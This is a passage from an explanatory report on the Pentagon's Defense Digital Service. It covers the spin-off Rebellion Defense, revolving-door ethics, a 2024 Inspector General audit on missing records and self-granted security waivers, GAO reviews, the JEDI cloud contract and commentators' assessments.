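The complaints about the company may not be representative, because former employees who agree to talk to a reporter are likely to be the unhappy ones. The two most critical articles also have the same author, who discussed the second on a Lawfare podcast, Patja, McBrien and Guyer's *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup* (2022). The contract figures are stronger evidence than the complaints, and they suggest that investors paid for sales that had not yet happened.

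### From software to radar

The following year, Rebellion failed to land a Pentagon contract worth tens of millions of dollars, laid off about 90 people and closed its British operations, according to *Military AI Startup Rebellion Defense*, a secondhand summary of a 2023 investigation. The summary puts the company's total contract value for 2023 at about $20 million, after Lynch had projected between $50 million and almost $100 million. Rebellion's spokesperson said the Pentagon had not awarded the contract to anyone and called this an example of the difficulties startups face there.

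This kind of summary is weak evidence, but other sources support parts of it. Vox had already reported that Rebellion let most of its UK staff go in 2022, although the company announced a follow-on contract from the UK Ministry of Defence in March 2023. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2023) reported that an interim chief executive replaced Lynch in May and that Lynch left on 20 September. According to the summary, the board wanted him out. Lynch told Defense One that he was ready for "new endeavors" and remained one of the largest shareholders.

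Ben FitzGerald, an early investor and former Pentagon acquisition official, took over the company. He told Defense One that the annual value of its contracts had risen 50 percent in 2023, though it could still have missed a much higher target. The Army and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, were using Nova. FitzGerald thought startups became secure only when they won regular production contracts from the military services, rather than research money for products that might never be used. DDS's prototypes had faced a similar problem.

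Rebellion then made some progress with the Navy, winning a contract in 2024 to improve target recognition. In April 2025 the company announced that the Navy had expanded the contract. The Navy placed the order through Tradewinds, the CDAO's purchasing program. The company says it won the original contract in a competition, and there is no sign that its founder's old ties to DDS played a part.

The expansion is the last item in Rebellion Defense's archived list of announcements. By August 2026, Rebellion Defense's web address belonged to Rebellion Industries, whose chief executive, Shu Chowdhury, calls himself the founder. The new company makes sensors and software to protect data centers and other critical sites from drones. An archived page from Rebellion describes "an old name given new meaning" and a newly formed team. The job board Remote First Jobs lists the new company as founded in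 2025, with 11 to 50 people and a product called Iris.

It is unclear whether Chowdhury bought the old company, its software or only the brand. In November 2026 the South Korean manufacturer Hanwha Systems agreed to supply Rebellion Industries with short-range radars under a pilot contract, according to Fox and Lion's *Hanwha Systems exports AESA drone radar to U.S* (2026). The radars will go first to civilian sites such as oil refineries and stadiums. The contract was Hanwha's first to export the radar to the US (Lim, *Hanwha Systems wins first US deal for drone-detection radar*, 2026). This business seems to have little connection with DDS beyond the name.

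### Other alumni

Most former DDS employees went back to ordinary jobs and have no public profile. The three people below are exceptions.

Jack Cable has the clearest path from DDS's work into AI security. He was already a skilled hacker when the Pentagon found him at 17 through the Hack the Air Force bug bounty, where he did very well. He then worked at DDS and later at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian cyber defense agency, where he pressed software makers to build safer products. After leaving the agency in 2025, he co-founded Corridor, which looks for security problems in code written with AI.

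Katie Savage, who led DDS after Brett Goldstein, took her experience repairing government systems to Maryland, where she became the state's secretary of information technology in 2023. Goldstein went to Vanderbilt University, where he advises the chancellor on national security and has studied Chinese influence campaigns that use AI. He had been a senior technology official in Chicago long before he joined DDS, so DDS deserves only part of the credit for his later career.

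### The revolving door

Critics of the "revolving door" worry that officials who expect to join or found a contractor will serve its interests while in government, or sell their connections afterwards. These critics could cite Rebellion as an example. Camarillo still worked for the Pentagon when the founders first sought money, and their presentation to investors advertised "her present leadership role in U.S. Army Cyber Command". One venture capitalist told Guyer that the founders had no new product and were selling their knowledge of the Pentagon and their relationships with senior officers.

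People also moved from Rebellion into government. Two employees joined President-elect Joe Biden's transition teams in 2020, one of them on the Defense Department team. David Recordon, an adviser to the company, became the White House's director of technology and returned to Rebellion as chief technology officer in 2022. Schmidt sat on Rebellion's board while he chaired a national commission that urged the Pentagon to adopt more AI. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, called that "an obvious conflict of interest".

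Rebellion also paid for a 2020 project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that urged the government to use more machine learning in intelligence. The project's website listed Kathleen Hicks, who later set up the CDAO, as a senior adviser. The institute defended its scholars' independence.

Federal ethics law covers some of this. Officials may not take part in a matter that would affect a company they are negotiating a job with. After leaving, they may never represent someone else before the government on a specific contract they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for contracts that were only under their responsibility in their last year in government. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department for at least a year. But the law generally lets former officials found companies that sell to the department,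 and lets most of them advise the colleagues who do the selling. Guyer's articles don't accuse Rebellion's founders of breaking these rules, but they are evidence that the rules allow a great deal.

The usual answer to critics is that few engineers would take a large pay cut for a two-year tour of duty if it shut them out of their industry afterwards. Carter had also wanted people to move in both directions between the Pentagon and industry. Rebellion's record suggests that connections help companies less than critics fear. It had a former DDS director, a former Pentagon cost chief and a retired general, but won only a few million dollars in public contracts in 2022.

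That answer is convincing about sales but less so about policy. A company can help persuade the government to buy more military AI without winning much of the business itself, so its contract totals would not reflect that influence. A longer ban on contact with former colleagues would not have prevented this influence, because much of it came through advisers, investors and sponsored research.

The question has come up again with DOGE, whose former engineers have founded defense startups, WIRED reported in May 2026. DDS had to request waivers, while DOGE could push agencies to cancel contracts and cut staff. People who held such power over possible customers and competitors have a more serious conflict of interest than DDS's engineers did, even if they never misuse what they learned.

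## What lessons have auditors and commentators drawn?

The Inspector General's main lesson is that even a team built for speed must document its work. In a 2024 audit, the Inspector General could not assess half of the DDS projects examined because records were missing, and found that two DDS directors had exempted their own team from security rules. Commentators disagree about whether DDS needed more freedom or more supervision, and about what caused its end.

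### The 2024 audit

The DoD Office of Inspector General examined whether DDS's engagements had achieved their purpose and followed the rules, in an audit it began in August 2021 and published in May 2024. DDS listed 92 engagements, six of them classified. The auditors removed a duplicate and two that an earlier review had covered, then chose 12 of different types and priorities. They later dropped one because it was too new to judge and another because DDS had started it on its own initiative and then abandoned it.

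Five of the remaining 10 engagements met their intended purpose. The auditors couldn't tell whether the other five did, because DDS lacked proper records of their purpose, work and results.

The auditors warn that these results can't be projected to the rest of DDS's work because they did not choose the sample statistically. Defense One's *Defense Digital Service directors used unauthorized tech tools, watchdog finds* mistakenly calls the selection random. Leaving out the abandoned project may also have made DDS look slightly better.

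An engagement could meet its purpose even if the client stopped using the software a year later. The auditors wrote that officials could not assess how the department used DDS's solutions or what difference they made without better records.

### Missing records

One of the five unclear engagements ended in a written report. DDS still had the report but had no meeting notes and no proof that the client had received it or accepted its advice. The client couldn't find any records of the work or anyone who knew about it first-hand. For an engagement from 2018, DDS had a charter and some progress reviews but couldn't tell the auditors how to reach the officials it had worked with.

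DDS kept its files in shared online folders and group chats. A former director told the auditors that DDS had lost some older data that way. In October 2020 that director gave project managers guidance on running engagements but never put it in writing. The director also had them use software to track new engagements, but the staff did not track every project.

Washington Headquarters Services, which provides administrative support to the Secretary's staff, was supposed to make sure that DDS had a records program. Its officials said they had emailed DDS about it twice and received no answer, but they couldn't find those emails. Its director, Regina Meiners, objected that her office could assess other offices' record-keeping but could not force them to pay for it. The auditors replied that her office had never assessed DDS.

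Short terms of service made the gaps in DDS's records worse. Some of the five successful engagements also had incomplete records, but the people who had worked on them were still in the department and could explain what had happened. DDS staff normally left after two or four years, so the team needed written records more than an ordinary office did. Yet it had not held an after-action review, the military's usual review of what went well and what went badly, for any engagement in the sample, so new staff could easily repeat an earlier team's mistakes.

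### How directors waived the rules for themselves

In January 2023 the department's hotline received a complaint that DDS was using unauthorized software under waivers it had granted itself, although its charter only let it request waivers from the offices that had issued the rules.

DDS gave the DoD Office of Inspector General copies of three waivers dated between 2017 and 2020, each on DDS's own letterhead and signed by a DDS director. Nobody from the offices responsible for the rules had approved them.

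The waivers covered seven policies, two of which are blacked out in the public version of the audit. The other five deal with electronic messaging, general cybersecurity, the approval of new systems, the protection of the department's network, and cloud security.

DDS put "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, on commercial cloud services. The auditors list six of the services it used most. One had the department's approval for that kind of information, two had approval only for less sensitive material, and three had no approval.

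DDS's lawyer told the auditors that precedent had essentially established the power to issue these waivers. The first director had issued one, and the next had issued two similar ones. This history explains how the habit formed, but it is a weak defense because breaking a charter once does not change its terms. DDS could argue more convincingly that it was hired to bring in commercial tools and the department was slow to approve them, but the charter already offered a fast route, with an answer due in four business days, and the directors did not use it for these waivers.

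One former director also approved the use of a system that belonged to another part of the department, without the authority to do so. The approval let people discuss sensitive information on a messaging app and required them to set their messages to delete automatically. Federal and department rules require staff to keep records of official business for at least seven years. A later director withdrew the approval in November 2022.

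The Inspector General had already examined messaging in a 2021 investigation of Brett Goldstein, then the director. It found no support for allegations that he had mistreated subordinates, but found that he had used an unauthorized app and condoned its use. Defense One identifies the app as Signal.

After the merger, other parts of the CDAO began using the unauthorized tools too, and DDS was still using some when the audit came out. The auditors concluded that using these tools had exposed the department's information to extra risk. They did not find a leak, but they told the CDAO to check whether there had been one.

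A former DDS director transferred 174 million of the Defense Department's internet addresses to a contractor for a pilot project, which alarmed some members of Congress. The addresses made up about 4 percent of all those in IPv4, the internet's older numbering system. Auditors told Congress in July 2022 that the transfer broke no policy because the DDS charter gave the director broad authority to start projects that looked for cybersecurity weaknesses.

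### What happened to the recommendations

Radha Plumb, who then led the CDAO, agreed with the entire audit. The auditors accepted her plans for seven of their 15 recommendations but thought she had promised too little on seven others. For example, she had ordered a review of the tools currently in use, but they wanted to know about everything DDS had used since 2015, including whether old data was still on companies' servers. Washington Headquarters Services rejected the remaining recommendation, which was to ensure that the other offices it served had records programs.

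Plumb also wrote that DDS now completed an after-action review for every project, whatever its size. The auditors asked for one of these reviews and proof that the CDAO's leaders had received it. The people whose work a formal review process would have covered had resigned by 30 September 2025. The CDAO still had not put that process in place on that date, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

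It is unclear how many of the 15 recommendations remain open. The semiannual report explains the delay for only two, the after-action reviews and the checks on other offices' records. This may mean that the CDAO had dealt with the rest, but an undated list from the DoD Office of Inspector General on a federal oversight website shows all 15 as open.

The CDAO has yet to resolve other issues raised by the same watchdog, now called the DoW Office of Inspector General. The office's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* covers open recommendations from several earlier evaluations, including a November 2024 review of how the CDAO governs and buys AI.

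### What GAO examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, does not appear to have evaluated DDS itself. The Inspector General's audit lists only one GAO review related to DDS in the preceding five years, a February 2021 report on Operation Warp Speed, the program to develop COVID-19 vaccines. The audit's summary of that report doesn't mention DDS. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out a 2020 Inspector General report on a contract that DDS had worked on.

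In August 2016, GAO reviewed the US Digital Service and 18F, a similar team at the General Services Administration. Agencies that had worked with them were generally satisfied. But neither team fully measured its results, and the White House had not made clear how digital service teams inside agencies should work with those agencies' chief information officers. DDS was nine months old at the time. Eight years later, the Inspector General found that DDS couldn't show its results and had ignored rules that the Pentagon's chief information officer helps enforce.

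GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) counts 450 DIU prototype awards from fiscal year 2016 through 2023. DIU reported that 51 percent of the completed prototypes had gone into production. DDS never published a comparable figure for its prototypes.

Even so, GAO found that DIU had no complete process for judging its performance. In 2023 DIU had set itself the harder task of filling the military's most critical gaps with large quantities of commercial technology. It had not yet decided how to measure progress toward that goal, and the number of prototypes in production doesn't show whether a gap has closed. Research and development funding for DIU and its related programs had grown from $185 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million in 2024. DIU agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations.

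DDS was therefore not alone in keeping poor records of its results. DIU at least knew how many of its projects had moved past the prototype stage, partly because each prototype began with a formal agreement with a company. DDS's work often began with a request for help and ended when its engineers left.

### The JEDI cloud contract

DDS's most disputed work was on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over 10 years. In September 2017 the deputy defense secretary put DDS in charge of the first stage of the purchase. Officials argued that the military couldn't use AI well while its data was spread across many separate systems. They wanted a shared cloud that would bring data and computing power together and reach troops in the field.

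The department decided to hire a single provider, and competitors suspected that it had Amazon in mind. They pointed to Deap Ubhi, a DDS product manager who had worked for Amazon. He spent about seven weeks on JEDI in fall 2017, then withdrew and went back to Amazon.

Oracle protested to GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts, and lost in November 2018. It then sued in the Court of Federal Claims and lost again in July 2019. The court accepted the department's conclusion that conflicts of interest had not tainted the purchase, and found that Oracle could not have met the minimum requirements anyway. An appeals court upheld the result in 2020, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2021.

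The department chose Microsoft over Amazon for the JEDI contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump's hostility toward the company had influenced the choice, and a judge halted work on the contract in February 2020.

In April 2020 the Inspector General reported that Ubhi had violated ethics rules by hiding his job talks with Amazon, but that his brief work on JEDI had not affected the outcome. The office also found it reasonable to use one provider. It could not determine whether the White House had interfered, because the department's lawyers had limited what witnesses could say.

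The department canceled JEDI in July 2021, saying its needs had changed. It cited new AI projects among the reasons, though AI had also been an argument for starting JEDI. In December 2022, more than five years after DDS began the JEDI purchase, the department signed a replacement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The new contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, was worth up to $9 billion.

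DDS was only partly responsible for the delay to JEDI. The chief information officer had taken over the program in 2018, and the lawsuit that stopped it was over the later choice of Microsoft. But DDS had taken on a purchase that rivals were almost certain to challenge, and one employee's undisclosed job talks gave them an argument that took years to resolve.

### What commentators make of it

Supporters of teams like DDS say such teams need a powerful sponsor and room to question the rules. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, gives an example from DDS in *Recoding America* (2023). A DDS team helping with delayed software for controlling GPS satellites found that a component called an enterprise service bus was slowing the system down. The engineers believed they had to use it, but the team traced the supposed requirement to general guidance that had become stricter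 as each layer of the bureaucracy passed it on. Pahlka argues that officials often obey rules that nobody meant to be so rigid, and that an outsider with support from the top can ask where those rules came from.

Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who led DIU under Carter, make a similar case for sponsorship in *Unit X* (2024), which describes how much their office relied on Carter's direct backing to overcome resistance. The first bug bounty also supports this view, since lawyers had rejected the same idea before DDS and Carter took it up.

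A later Inspector General review of messaging apps also partly supports DDS's defenders. DefenseScoop reported that the Inspector General recommended a clearer waiver process and asked for evidence that the department's own tools met its operational needs. These recommendations suggest that the official tools were inadequate, waivers were hard to get, or both.

The opposite view is that DDS's freedom from ordinary procedures left too little for others to use. In a statement from the DoD Office of Inspector General, Inspector General Robert Storch blamed weak oversight for letting DDS officials exceed their authority and neglect their records. His auditors acknowledged that the department had created DDS partly to work quickly, but said that without records it could not turn what it learned into methods for others to use.

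These two views are easier to reconcile than they look. In Pahlka's example, the team had to find out where a rule came from and whether it was binding. DDS skipped that step when it granted itself waivers, so the rules stayed the same for everyone else. If DDS had asked the responsible offices and appealed their refusals, those offices would have had to defend the rules or change them, and there would have been a written record.

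The vulnerability disclosure program has outlived DDS, though, because a permanent office with its own staff runs it. Meiners made the same point about record-keeping, writing that outside help was no guarantee unless the head of an office gave the work money and priority.

Others, including DDS's last director, Jennifer Hay, blame DOGE for the team's end. The DDS resignations were a small part of the Pentagon's staff losses. Within a year of announcing its cuts, the Pentagon lost about 110,000 civilian employees, or 14 percent, according to a Defense One (2026) article on GAO's findings. The Pentagon hired about 30,000 people for jobs exempt from its hiring freeze.

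A hiring freeze is especially dangerous for a team like DDS because, if everyone serves two years, the team has to replace half its people every year to stay the same size. But the freeze and DOGE can't explain most of DDS's decline since 2019. DOGE had existed for only three months when the last staff resigned, and the team would have lost about an eighth of its people to normal turnover in that time.

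The 2022 merger is a more plausible cause of the earlier decline. Recruits may have found a branch of an AI office less attractive than a small team reporting to the Secretary. The timing fits, but the department has not published yearly staff numbers that would show whether people began leaving before or after the merger. The merger also led to security reviews, a benefit that supporters of independence tend to overlook. In September 2023 the CDAO appointed an official to assess the security risks of its software, and that official began checking tools that DDS had used for years without such a review.
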